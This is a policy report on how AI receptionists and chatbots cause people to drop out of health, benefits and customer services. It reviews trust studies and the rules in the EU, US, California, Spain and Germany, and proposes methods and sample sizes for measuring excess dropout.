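Even AI that only does office work can make people less willing to see a doctor who uses it. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a fictional doctor. If the doctor used AI for administrative tasks, average trust fell from 3.88 to 3.66 and willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.32. Willingness was slightly lower still for a doctor who used AI for diagnosis (3.16), but the difference between the two uses could have been due to chance. The participants did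 not clearly distinguish between booking software and diagnostic software, although regulators treat them very differently. Participants were judging a stranger and might be more forgiving of a doctor they already knew.

Professionals have the same bias. The clinicians in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* could not tell whether psychological advice came from an AI or an expert, but they rated advice higher when they believed an expert had written it.

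The label may matter less than the advice itself. In a newer experiment, *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum et al. (2026) found that people believed a nurse more than an AI, but that whether the advice matched their intuitions made a bigger difference. People were especially doubtful of counterintuitive advice when the risk was high. Someone with mild-seeming symptoms might therefore doubt correct advice to go to hospital, whether it comes from a chatbot or a nurse.

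### Reluctance to start with a chatbot

Some people avoid a chatbot before it has failed them. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) paid online participants to choose between two ways of resolving a simulated request. They could wait in line for a live agent who always solved the problem, or start at once with a chatbot that might fail and send them to the line. Participants had to sit through some of their choices in real time, so slow choices took up more of their own time.

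Each participant made several sets of 11 choices. Someone who only wanted to save time would have chosen the chatbot route about 5.5 times per set. In one version, the researchers removed all mention of a chatbot and all uncertainty, so the options differed only in having one stage or two. People still chose the two-stage route just 4.47 times when the waits were short and 4.32 times when they were long. They chose it even less often when the first stage might fail. Calling the first stage a chatbot made a further difference only when the waits were long.

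Kagan and colleagues call this "gatekeeper aversion", a reluctance to start with a step that may only pass the customer on. When a chatbot and a person followed the same process with the same success rate, 51 out of 100 people chose the chatbot. A human receptionist who can only take messages might therefore put callers off in much the same way.

Avoiding a chatbot can also be the faster choice. Kagan and colleagues asked 400 people about their recent customer service contacts. Most chatbot users had waited less than a minute, but the chatbots had resolved only 34% to 42% of requests, against 79% to 87% for live agents. Ignoring any extra delay from being passed on, it saves time to start with the chatbot only if:

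minutes spent with the chatbot < chance that it solves the problem × minutes it takes to get help from a person

If getting help from a person takes 10 minutes and the chatbot succeeds 38% of the time, the chatbot is worth trying for up to 3.8 minutes, so a caller is right to refuse to spend five minutes on it. If the chatbot succeeded 80% of the time, it would be worth up to eight minutes, and the same refusal would waste the caller's time. Newer chatbots may well succeed more often than those in the survey, but callers who learned to avoid the old ones can't easily find that out.

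Kagan and colleagues also tested two inexpensive remedies. Showing people the average total wait for each route made them choose the chatbot more often when the waits were long. Having the chatbot admit that it couldn't solve a problem, instead of offering a wrong solution, helped when the waits were short. *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, the published version of the research, recommends that firms rethink their staffing and queues when they add a chatbot.

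### What people did afterwards

Most of these experiments record what people say within minutes of reading a short text. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review from September 2026, found that research on whether people follow a chatbot's advice or seek care also relied largely on what people intended to do rather than on what they did.

A trial at a Chinese public hospital shows that patients' stated intentions can mislead. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave randomly selected patients access to a chatbot before their appointments, in an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits. In a survey, 84.5% of the patients with access said they intended to follow their doctor's advice fully, compared with 90% of the others. But the hospital's records showed no meaningful difference in how many patients kept their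 appointments, bought their medicines or completed their tests. Three to six months later, the two groups were still using outpatient care at similar rates.

Of the users who answered the survey, 84% rated the chatbot very helpful, so the trial did not test the effect of a bad encounter, but their confidence in the doctor seems to have suffered. The trial could also have missed a modest effect, since only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot. If it had made those users five percentage points less likely to attend, attendance in the whole group would have fallen by less than one point. Patients with access were 1.2 points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, a difference of borderline statistical significance. They may have recovered sooner, gone elsewhere or given up.

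The clearest sign of a lasting effect comes from debt collection. Choi and colleagues studied an online lender in China that randomly assigned some overdue borrowers to AI callers and others to human callers, with humans calling everyone from the sixth day. By the fifth day, the AI callers had collected less than the human callers, a gap equal to 12% of the overdue balance. The gap fell to 0.8% by day 30 but barely shrank further over the next 11 months. Borrowers who had started with the AI were also one to two percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments. When an inexperienced human made the first call instead, the lender made up the loss within days.

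A borrower avoiding a lender is very different from a patient who stops calling the doctor, and lost trust is only one possible explanation for the borrowers' behavior. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. Borrowers may also have learned from the first calls that the lender was easy to ignore. The AI callers were also older technology, and their biggest improvement came in 2021.

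Researchers would need about 15,000 people in each group to reliably detect a rise in dropout from 10% to 11%. The experiments on trust had between about 100 and 410, so they could not have reliably detected a change in behaviour as small as the lender's. Yet one percentage point matters a great deal to a service that takes millions of calls. The long dip in Medicaid enrolment after Indiana's automation would fit a lasting loss of trust, but Wu and Meyer could not establish its cause.

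Services could learn more from their own breakdowns. If an automated booking line fails one morning, the people who ring that morning should be much like those who rang at the same time a week earlier. A large network of surgeries could compare how many callers from each morning saw any doctor over the following year. This would test the effect of a real failure on patients without anyone having to cause one.

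### Trusting too much

People can also be harmed by trusting a system too much. Chen and colleagues cite research in which a large majority of users followed personal advice from chatbots, even when the stakes were high. In their own trial, the chatbot attached cautions to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Among patients with access to it, prescriptions fell by 4.6 points from 87% of patients, and tests rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Some patients probably avoided drugs they didn't need, but others may have missed drugs that would have helped. The researchers do not claim to know whether patients were better off overall.

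If ChatGPT Health tells a patient with a serious asthma attack to see a doctor within two days, the patient would be safer ignoring that advice. Distrust can therefore protect people, and a regulator that counted every loss of trust as a harm would favour the most persuasive chatbot over the most accurate one.

Some people prefer a machine for embarrassing matters, as some gender minority patients did when they referred themselves for therapy in England. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* cites findings that patients may disclose more when they know they are talking to a machine. Choi and colleagues cite research suggesting that people mind less if a machine sees them do something wrong than if a person does. This could make it easier for a patient to admit to heavy drinking, but also for a borrower to break a promise. So a chatbot might be good at taking a sensitive medical history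 but poor at getting someone to promise to come back for a scan.

### When losing trust is the right response

Whether a loss of trust is harmful depends on whether the person is right about the service and whether they can get help another way. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Another route exists | No other route |
|---|---|---|
| **The person is right** | A patient whom the phone system can't understand moves to another surgery | A patient whom the phone system can't understand stops seeking care |
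| **The person is wrong** | A claimant who has read about another state's errors applies on paper instead of online | A claimant who has read about another state's errors never applies |

The patient who stops seeking care is harmed even though she is right about the phone system. Because she is right, reassuring her would not help. The surgery has to fix the system or give her another way to get care. The claimant who never applies might benefit from better information, if this state's system is more accurate than the one in the news.

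Longoni and colleagues' remedy of telling people that algorithms differ would suit that claimant. They suspect that people are often wrong to generalise, since government agencies either build their own systems or buy them from various contractors. But the particular systems do have to differ. Many surgeries in South Yorkshire use the same AI receptionist, Emma, so a patient who has failed to get past it at one surgery has good reason to expect the same trouble at the next.

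## Which rules still apply after a system is labelled low-risk?

Data protection, consumer and accessibility law apply whatever risk level an AI system has, and a new Spanish law gives customers a right to reach a person. These laws partly protect people who give up at an automated step, but hardly any of them require anyone to find out how many people do. Even the duties that come with the EU's high-risk label would probably miss most of these people.

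### What the high-risk label would add in the EU

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as amended in July 2026. A booking assistant is not subject to any of the duties in the table below, and neither is an exempt form checker. For now, the high-risk systems in Annex III are not subject to them either, because the rules for those systems do not apply yet.

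| Duty for high-risk systems | Who must act | Could it reveal dropout? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess effects on fundamental rights before first use | Mainly public bodies and private firms that provide public services | Yes, if the assessor thinks of it |
| Monitor the system in use | Deployer | Only if the provider's instructions cover it |
| Collect data on performance throughout the system's life | Provider | Perhaps, depending on what counts as performance |
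| Report serious incidents | Mainly the provider | Rarely |
| Explain individual decisions on request | Deployer | No, because people who leave get no decision |

The fundamental rights assessment is the most promising. A benefits office would have to name the groups the system is likely to affect, the specific harms they might suffer and what the office would do if those harms occurred, including how people could complain. An official who worked through this carefully might well think of claimants who can't manage the phone. But an office could also complete the assessment by considering only wrong decisions.

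The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. If an assistant is meant to book appointments, a caller who hangs up without one could count as a failure. If the provider instead describes the purpose as processing requests, a caller who never completed a request might not count at all.

Serious incidents include those that lead "directly or indirectly" to a death or to serious harm to someone's health. This could in principle cover the case of the man whose tumour went undiagnosed for months after he hung up on a booking line. But the provider has to report an incident only after finding a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and nobody would have a reason to look. The high-risk rules would help a little if somebody did look, because they require deployers to keep the system's logs for at least six months.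 A hospital that found the tumour in September might be just in time to trace a call from March.

### What every AI system must do

Providers must design any AI system that talks to people to make clear, by the first interaction at the latest, that it is an AI, unless this is obvious. This is the main duty under the Act that would still apply to an AI receptionist. Disclosure could increase dropout, since AI callers persuaded far fewer borrowers once they disclosed that they were AI. People have a good claim to know what they are talking to, but the Act doesn't require anyone to offer another route to people who hang up when they find out.

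Providers and deployers must also support AI literacy among their staff, taking into account the people they use the system on. Before the 2026 amendment weakened this duty, they had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. A well-trained receptionist might notice that certain patients never get through, but no rule requires her to write it down.

National authorities can investigate any AI system, whatever its label, if they have sufficient reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. They must pay particular attention to vulnerable groups. If the system breaks the AI Act's rules, the authority can order the company to correct or withdraw it. If the system follows the rules but is still dangerous, a separate article lets the authority order changes, but only to high-risk systems. An AI receptionist that properly discloses that it is an AI may have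 broken no rule. An authority could therefore conclude that the receptionist is harming patients, for example through dropout, and have no clear power under the Act to intervene.

Anyone can also complain to the authority, but only about an infringement of the Act, and a patient whose speech the phone system could not recognise would struggle to identify one.

The 2026 amendment added a provision that could help an organisation find out who is leaving. It allows providers and deployers of any AI system, in exceptional cases, to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could endanger people or lead to unlawful discrimination. A surgery might rely on this to check whether callers with a disability hang up more often than others. The safeguards are strict, and the provision does not require anyone to check.

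The Act also encourages voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk, with measurable targets on subjects such as accessibility and effects on vulnerable people. A provider could choose to adopt a dropout target under such a code.

### Data protection, consumer and accessibility law

The AI Act leaves the EU's data protection and consumer law in place. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must assess the impact in advance if its use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk, as large-scale use of health data usually is. A hospital would probably need to do this for an AI phone line that records symptoms, even if the line is not high-risk under the AI Act. But the assessment concerns what happens to the data, and a caller who hangs up early leaves very little of it. The GDPR also gives people a right to human intervention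 when a machine alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. That would help a claimant whom an algorithm refused, but not one who never finished the form.

Consumer law comes closer to addressing the problem. When EU regulators judge whether a trader has behaved aggressively, one factor is whether it put onerous barriers in the way of customers who wanted to cancel or exercise other contractual rights. A chatbot that sends people in circles when they try to leave a phone contract could be such a barrier. However, public health service patients and benefit claimants, who have the most to lose, do not usually count as consumers under this law.

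EU accessibility law covers the websites and apps of public bodies, along with some consumer services such as banking and online shopping. It should prevent some dropout among people with disabilities, even if nobody measures it. A phone line at a doctor's surgery is not clearly covered, although national equality law may protect its callers.

### What US federal agencies must check

The White House budget office regulates federal agencies' own use of AI through memo M-25-21. The full text, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), is in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The memo merged the Biden administration's separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety into one category, "high-impact AI", according to *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* from the think tank Brookings.

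Under the memo, AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, someone's health or access to critical government services. Like the EU's rules, this definition depends on decisions. But the memo also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, one of which concerns people's "ability to apply for" critical federal services and benefits. That wording could cover someone who never manages to submit an application. The memo also says AI can create risks when nobody can readily see that it has made a decision, for example when it "silently declines to take an action".

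The Social Security phone agent could count as high-impact or not. If a widow calls to claim survivor benefits and the agent treats her question as answered and hangs up, it has affected her ability to apply. But the presumption of high impact covers only AI that is a principal basis for an agency's decision or action, and giving out general information may be neither. An official who decides that a presumed use is not high-impact must justify this in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary. The EU requires nothing similar for a booking line that matches no entry in Annex III.

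For high-impact uses, the memo comes close to requiring a measure of excess dropout. Before deployment, the agency must assess the expected benefit, including costs and customer experience, "as compared to existing agency processes". It must also consider the potential effects of not using AI, which could include callers giving up because a phone line is understaffed. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system reviews the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system for harm and stop using it if it does not meet the minimum requirements. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were following these practices.

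An agency could do all this and still learn nothing about callers who hung up. The memo defines customer experience as the public's perceptions of, and satisfaction with, its interactions with an agency. A survey of people who reached the end of a call would fit that definition, and Social Security already surveys only callers who spoke to an employee. Agencies must let the public comment on a high-impact system where appropriate, but few people who hung up in frustration would look for a feedback page. Watching people use the system would reveal more, but the memo only recommends it. Agencies must also offer human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, to people affected by AI-enabled decisions, but a caller who gave up has no decision to appeal.

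Under the memo, a chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Small, short pilots are mostly exempt. The memo also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, though such software can do a lot of damage. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Use of AI by Government Healthcare Agencies*, the law professor Diane Hoffmann describes how states used rule-based systems in 2023 to decide who could stay on Medicaid. Programming errors, bad data and weak oversight led to hundreds of thousands of improper terminations. The memo would not have applied to those systems even if they had used AI, because it binds only federal agencies.

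Hoffmann also objects that the federal assessments assume an agency will use AI and never address whether it should. This is a little too strong, since agencies must consider the effects of not using AI and must stop using it if they can't reduce the risks enough. But an agency that has already moved its staff off the phones would find it hard to go back.

### Rules for patient messages and patient care tools

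California's law AB 3030 has applied since 1 January 2025 to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate clinical information to patients. These messages must carry a disclaimer and clear instructions for contacting a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them, according to the law firm BCLP's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare*. This rule is better than the EU's because a patient who distrusts the message can use the instructions to reach a person.

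The law's definition of clinical information, reproduced in the law firm Sidley's *California AB 3030* (2024), excludes appointment scheduling, billing and other clerical matters. The exclusion was still in the state code in May 2026, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. A clinic must therefore tell a patient how to reach a person when an AI explains her test result, but it doesn't have to when an AI handles her booking, even if the AI fails to book the test.

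State licensing authorities enforce the law against facilities and clinics, and the Medical Board enforces it against doctors. They could act if a clinic left out the disclaimer, but the law gives them no way to learn about patients who read the disclaimer and stopped replying.

In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services issued an anti-discrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. The rule covers tools that support clinical decisions, whether or not they use AI. As issued, it requires healthcare organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use factors such as race, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The department said this duty does not cover tools for administrative tasks such as scheduling. It would therefore not apply to the overbooking software that gave Black patients longer waits,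 although the law's general ban on discrimination would still apply to the clinic. But someone would have to notice the pattern before complaining, which is difficult when each patient sees only her own wait.

### A right to reach a person

Spain's customer service law applies regardless of a system's risk level or whether it uses AI. *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, Spain's official gazette, 2025) prohibits companies from making answering machines and similar systems the only way to reach them. A customer talking to a bot can ask for a person at any time, and the company must answer 95% of these requests within three minutes on average. It may not cut a caller off because the wait is too long, and it must give priority to elderly or disabled callers.

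The law covers companies of any size that supply basic services such as water, energy and transport, as well as large companies in other sectors. Telecoms and finance mainly follow their own rules. Companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply, according to the certification company Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*. It is therefore too early to know how well the law works.

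These rights should reduce the last term in the formula for people harmed, the share who find no other route. They can do so without a count of dropout, which is useful because dropout is almost never counted.

The law's definition of an answered call is also stricter than the one used for the English surgeries' figures. A call counts as answered only if the customer can explain why they are calling and ask for a person. The South Yorkshire phone system that kept repeating itself to a patient in serious pain would probably fail this test.

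A company can meet the targets even if many callers give up. Suppose a gas company's bot immediately answers all 1,000 calls the company receives and lets callers explain their problem and ask for a person. Of these callers, 200 ask for a person, and 190 of them reach one within three minutes. Another 120 hang up on the bot with their problem unsolved. The company has answered 100% of its calls and 95% of the requests for a person on time, although at least 12% of its callers gave up.

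Companies must publish a yearly evaluation of their service, and an outside auditor must check that each measurement is within 5% of the true value. The gas company's figures would pass. Its satisfaction surveys would miss the 120 too, because companies may survey customers only after resolving their problem. The law even counts some people who give up as successes, because it treats an incomplete complaint as resolved if the customer doesn't correct it in the time allowed, which is at least ten working days.

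Consumer authorities can penalise companies that break these rules, and companies have to prove that they complied. But according to its preamble, the law applies to public bodies only when they act as businesses, so it probably doesn't cover a benefits office.

Other Spanish rules protect some of the people who deal with such offices. A 2015 law on administrative procedure, quoted in a November 2025 notice (BOE, 2025), lets individuals choose at any time whether to deal with public bodies electronically, unless they are legally required to do so. In Catalonia, an amendment published in December 2025 (BOE, 2025) prohibits compulsory advance booking for in-person service. A similar rule for doctors would have stopped one South Yorkshire surgery from ending same-day booking in person.

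Similar rights exist or are under discussion elsewhere. An EU directive on financial contracts made at a distance, which member states had to apply from June 2026, gives consumers a right to human help when a company uses online tools such as chatbots. In the US, Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. Their bill would require companies to tell callers when they are talking to an AI and transfer them to a person on request.

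A right to reach a person helps only people who know about it and are willing to ask, and few patients in South Yorkshire knew they could ask to bypass the AI receptionist.

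## Could a risk framework count dropout without calling everything high-risk?

Yes, if regulators require operators to count dropout even when a system isn't labelled high-risk. A booking line could keep its low-risk label while its operator measured how many callers give up, compared with the service it replaced. Germany has begun to require dropout figures from the makers of prescription health apps, though without that comparison. Detecting a difference between dropout rates of 10% and 12% takes about 3,800 people in each group. A national phone line could reach that number in a day, but an average GP surgery would need several months.

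### The argument over fixed categories

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, in *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence*, object that the AI Act's four risk categories depend on broad fields of application, so they can overstate or understate a system's risk. They would assess each system in the setting where people use it, with a method from climate research that combines four factors: the hazard (what could cause harm), the exposure (what it could damage), the vulnerability of those affected, and the response (whatever already reduces the risk). On a surgery's booking line, the hazard might be a system that mishears callers, and callers with impaired speech would be more vulnerable. A receptionist who picks up when the system fails would be part of the response. The same software could then be high-risk at one surgery and low-risk at another.

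A fixed list can be too strict as well as too lenient, since even a tool that only finds duplicate records may need an exemption. The list is also based on little measurement. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it relied heavily on public consultations and acknowledged that good evidence of harm from AI was scarce.

The main argument for fixed lists is that they are predictable and easy to apply. A developer can look up the category before writing any code, and an authority can check it without collecting data. The European Commission says its draft guidelines are meant to help authorities apply the rules uniformly, which would be much harder if every surgery had its own risk level. Novelli and colleagues accept that broad categories make systems easier to approve and monitor, and that their own method might deter investment at first. They suggest that the EU name the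 main risk factors for each field in advance.

The defence is convincing for the label, which has to exist before anyone can buy the system, but it is a much weaker argument against counting dropout. A law could list the services whose operators must measure dropout, and that list would be as predictable as Annex III.

### Is this step the only way in?

A regulator could ask whether an automated step is the only way to reach a service. This test is an inference from the evidence. The English therapy chatbot, which patients could bypass by phone or web form, seems to have brought people in, while some patients in South Yorkshire found no way to bypass Emma. A surgery would list every route to an appointment and check which ones a patient who had just failed on the phone could use that day. A web form would not count for someone without internet access. If no usable route remained, the surgery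 would have to measure dropout.

Under EU law, risk assessment already extends beyond a single task when several AI systems together influence a decision. But that rule depends on outputs passing from one system to the next, and a caller who hangs up produces no output to pass on.

Some risk ratings assume that users can get information elsewhere. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, a method for scoring bias in language models, sort nine uses into severe, moderate and mild harm. They rate general chatbots as mild partly because users "typically have access to alternative information sources". That assumption is reasonable for someone who also has a doctor, but much less so for someone whose clinic has replaced its nurse line with the chatbot. Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and that particular uses may need a different rating.

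The main difficulty is that a provider cannot know whether its system will be the only way to reach a service. Emma may be the only way to contact one surgery and one of three ways to contact another, and a surgery can change this at any time. The deployer would have to have the duty to assess this, but the AI Act has the provider classify a system before selling it.

### Making the label conditional

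A regulator could also let a system keep its low-risk label on condition that excess dropout stays below a limit. The provider would classify the task as it does now, and the deployer would measure dropout for perhaps a year. If excess dropout went over the limit, the deployer would have to fix the step or add another route. The system would lose its label only if that failed. This too is an inference, but Germany and the United States have each tried part of it.

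In Germany, public health insurers pay for certain apps that doctors prescribe. More than 75 have qualified since 2020, according to Covington's *Germany changes rules for digital health applications* (2026). Bundesgesetzblatt's *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung* (2026), an ordinance that took effect in February 2026, requires the makers of permanently listed apps to report the number and share of users who stopped early, the weeks in which they stopped and how many days they lasted on average. In a course of 90 days or more, anyone who doesn't use the app for three weeks in a row counts as a dropout, even if they return later. In a shorter course, the limit is a quarter of its length.

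The first reports, on the second half of 2026, are due by 15 April 2027. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices will check whether the figures are plausible and publish them once an app has data on at least 200 users in a quarter. Since January 2026, at least 20% of what insurers pay for an app has had to depend on its performance, so a high dropout rate could lower its price.

The German figures will show dropout but not excess dropout, because the ordinance does not require comparing users with similar patients who saw a therapist or got no treatment. A woman who stops in week five because she feels well counts the same as one who stops because she has lost hope. Counting starts when a patient first uses the app, so anyone who was prescribed it but never managed to log in is left out.

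Questionnaires on satisfaction and health should fill some of these gaps, because makers must include the answers of people who dropped out. Answering is voluntary, and makers may send only one reminder. But they must report the share of users who answered, so readers will know if hardly anyone did. The first results are due in April 2028.

The American example is the FDA's TEMPO pilot, which relaxes some device rules while makers collect data on how their products perform. Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door* reports that, before admitting a device, the agency considers whether it could pose a serious risk to patients. Patients must give "enhanced consent" after learning that the device is in a pilot and that some of their data will go to the FDA. This is fair to patients, but the results will leave out those who refuse.

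Asking providers to write down the dropout they expect would be cheaper, but voluntary risk statements suggest it would achieve little. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined about 461,000 descriptions of AI models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others. Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias, and little about fraud and manipulation, which arise from how people interact with AI. A legal duty would probably produce better statements, but a provider that has never measured dropout can only guess at it.

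### Scale and vulnerability

The AI Act already includes most of the criteria that a test of scale and vulnerability would need. Under *Article 7* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Commission must consider how widely people use a system when it decides whether to add a use to Annex III. It must also consider whether people can reasonably opt out of the outcome, and whether age, lack of knowledge or economic circumstances put them in a weak position. It must weigh the system's benefits, and it may not treat harm to health as easy to reverse.

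The Commission considers these questions only when it changes the list, and a provider classifying a booking line does not have to consider them. Extending them to providers is an inference from the Act's text.

Scale is the easier of the two to check. The Act already uses a numerical threshold for general-purpose AI models, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Computing power is a rough guide to risk, but it is easy to verify. A threshold for phone lines could be based on monthly contacts, which every phone system records. It would have to apply to the product as well as to each surgery. If each call has a 0.15% chance of ending in harm, a surgery that takes 5,000 calls a month harms seven or eight people a month. A product used by 200 such surgeries harms 1,500.

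The table applies both tests to four systems and shows whether their operators would have to count dropout.

| System | If the test is whether it is the only way in | If the test is scale and vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| The only phone line into a large group of surgeries | Yes | Yes |
| A therapy chatbot beside a phone line and a web form | No | Yes, if many people use it |
| A stress app with a million users | No | Probably, since some users will be ill |
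| A plumber's AI receptionist | No, because callers can ring another plumber | No |

The tests give different results for the therapy chatbot and the stress app. People who dislike the therapy chatbot can phone instead, so a duty to count would protect fewer of them. But counting referrals also showed researchers that the chatbot seemed to bring people in. The stress app does not lead to any service, so only the test of scale and vulnerability would cover the woman who uses it and concludes that nothing will help her depression.

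### A human route without a new label

Regulators could require companies to offer a route to a person, as Spain does for some, without creating a new risk label. Some callers don't know they can ask for a person, so an assistant could transfer the call automatically after failing to understand the caller twice. This would have helped the woman in Rotherham whose speech Emma could not make out, but not callers who hang up as soon as they hear a machine.

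The staff time required depends on how many callers need to reach a person. Suppose a group of surgeries takes 100,000 calls, receptionists need five minutes for each, and one caller in ten ends up with a person. The surgeries would need about 830 hours of staff time, against 8,300 if receptionists took every call. With less staff time than that, the callers who most needed a person would end up in a queue, and the surgeries would not know how many had left it unless somebody counted.

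### How to measure excess dropout

To measure excess dropout, researchers need to know how many callers the older service would have lost over the same period. The most direct method is to randomise callers. The phone system could randomly assign each number to the AI or to a receptionist, and keep it in the same group for later calls. But sending half the callers to the AI would shorten the receptionists' queue, so the comparison group would get a better service than the one the AI was supposed to replace.

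A staggered rollout avoids this problem because each surgery changes over completely. A network of 96 surgeries could introduce the assistant in four waves, three months apart, and draw lots for the order. Comparing the share of callers lost with the share lost in the same months at surgeries still using the old service would separate the assistant's effect from that of a flu season or a bank holiday. Indiana's welfare rollout also came in waves, but the order was not random, and the first counties were mostly rural.

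A benefits office that plans to automate its forms has to record how many applicants drop out of the current service before replacing it. The EU's duties for Annex III systems begin in December 2027, so the office has about a year to do this.

Dropout alone does not show how many people go without care. Researchers would also have to follow the people who left to learn how many needed the service and how many found care elsewhere. Phoning 400 of them would estimate each share to within about five percentage points if everyone answered. But the people who left are the least likely to pick up, so it would be better to check medical records, as the American suicide prevention trial did, to find out whether they saw any clinician in the following month.

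Results by group matter because overall dropout can fall while it rises sharply for some callers. Suppose one caller in ten has impaired speech. If an assistant raises dropout in that group from 10% to 25% and lowers it for everyone else from 10% to 8%, overall dropout falls from 10% to 9.7%.

### How many people it takes

The number of people needed in each group, when p₁ and p₂ are the two dropout rates, is roughly:

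people per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 comes from two conventional choices, 5% significance and 80% power. The first means a one in 20 chance of finding a difference when none exists, and the second means a four in five chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For rates of 10% and 12%, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.1056 = 0.1956. Dividing by 0.02², or 0.0004, gives 489, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 3,800.

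| Old dropout rate | New dropout rate | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 10% | 12% | 3,800 |
| 10% | 11% | 14,700 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of people needed, so a large harm to a small group can be found with fairly few people. Detecting the rise from 10% to 25% among callers with impaired speech would take only about 100 of them in each comparison group, or 1,000 callers in total per group, provided the surgery knew who they were.

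Randomising surgeries takes more callers than randomising individuals, because people who ring the same surgery have the same receptionists and opening hours. Suppose each surgery contributes 400 callers and surgeries' dropout rates typically differ from the average by three percentage points. Researchers would then need about five times as many callers, or 19,000 in each group, from 48 surgeries. The 96 surgeries in the staggered rollout would be about enough if half of them changed over and half did not. A rollout in four waves would need a separate calculation.

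Measuring the harm itself takes far more people than measuring dropout. Suppose one in ten of the people who leave needs care, and half of those find no other way to get it. A rise in dropout from 10% to 12% would then raise the share of callers who go without care from 0.5% to 0.6%. Detecting that increase would take about 86,000 people in each group, so a sensible study would measure dropout in everyone and follow up a sample of the people who left.

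A rule also has to specify what happens when a study finds no statistically significant increase in dropout. With 200 people in each group, a study would detect a rise from 10% to 12% only about one time in ten, so penalising only significant increases would reward providers for running small studies. A better rule would require the provider to show that excess dropout is below a limit, such as two percentage points. If the true dropout rates were equal, that would take about 3,500 people in each group.

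### Distant effects and unclear causes

One objection is that every task has distant effects. A confusing hospital car park can also make a patient give up and go home, but nobody wants to classify parking machines as high-risk for that reason. Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, faced a similar problem when they built seven charts from 774 cases of AI use to help developers spot harmful ideas early. To separate the risk that AI adds from the risk already present, they asked whether a system would consistently or frequently "add more risk to the baseline". Excess dropout applies the same question to the first point of contact with a service, by counting only the dropout that AI adds. A regulator could also just check whether people reach the next step of the pathway, such as seeing a clinician, without tracing effects on their health.

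Saxena and colleagues define performance as how well a system does a task that fulfils a human need, so a design team could reasonably read a high dropout rate as poor performance. Without that reading, an assistant that books everyone correctly might look safe on their charts, which deal with errors and performance. Their cases of harm came from incident databases and published research, which probably include few people who quietly hung up.

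The parking machine example does show a weakness in treating dropout as an AI risk. An understaffed phone queue can lose more callers than an AI receptionist, and a duty that applied only to the AI would give surgeries a reason to keep the queue. A fairer service standard would require every large point of first contact, automated or not, to report how many people drop out. This would also provide figures for the old service, which nearly every comparison lacks.

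Another objection is that nobody can say why a particular person left. If 1,200 out of 10,000 callers drop out where 1,000 would have before, the assistant has driven away at least 200, but no record shows which ones. A court case or incident report has to connect one person's harm to one cause. A regulator can decide whether a surgery should change its phone system without that link, because a randomised comparison shows the effect on the whole group. The comparison can't show whether the fault lies with the software or with a surgery that set it to ask too many questions, so someone would still have to listen to calls.

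### Costs and delay

Requiring measurement before deployment could block tools that shorten queues. In the example of the invented surgeries, the assistant left 150 more people without care in the bad case and brought care to 300 in the good one. Suppose a regulator does not know which case applies and requires a study that delays the assistant until the surgeries have received 100,000 calls. The delay prevents more harm than it causes only if the bad case is more than twice as likely as the good one.

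Counting dropouts during a staggered rollout delays the assistant much less and still reveals the bad case. Large improvements are also quick to confirm. Showing that dropout fell from 15% to 9%, as in the good case, would take only about 460 randomly assigned callers in each group, so providers of the most useful tools would have the least testing to do.

Opinion in Germany is divided on whether measuring the use and results of health apps is worth the cost. The health ministry, the Bundesministerium für Gesundheit, wants to make the use of apps more transparent and encourage makers to compete on quality. The digital health industry association, SVDGV (2025), supports measuring results if the method is scientifically sound and easy on patients, but it criticised the ministry's draft. A press release on Deutsches Apothekenportal (2026), a website for pharmacies, lists the measurement rules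 among the "superfluous" requirements that Germany should scrap. Covington doubts that the rules will do much for the quality of care and thinks makers could spend the money better.

These critics mostly represent or advise companies, but they may be right, since no reports have arrived yet. The burden should be lighter for phone lines, because the systems already log when each call starts and ends. A supplier that serves hundreds of surgeries could do the counting for all of them.

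### Gaming the number

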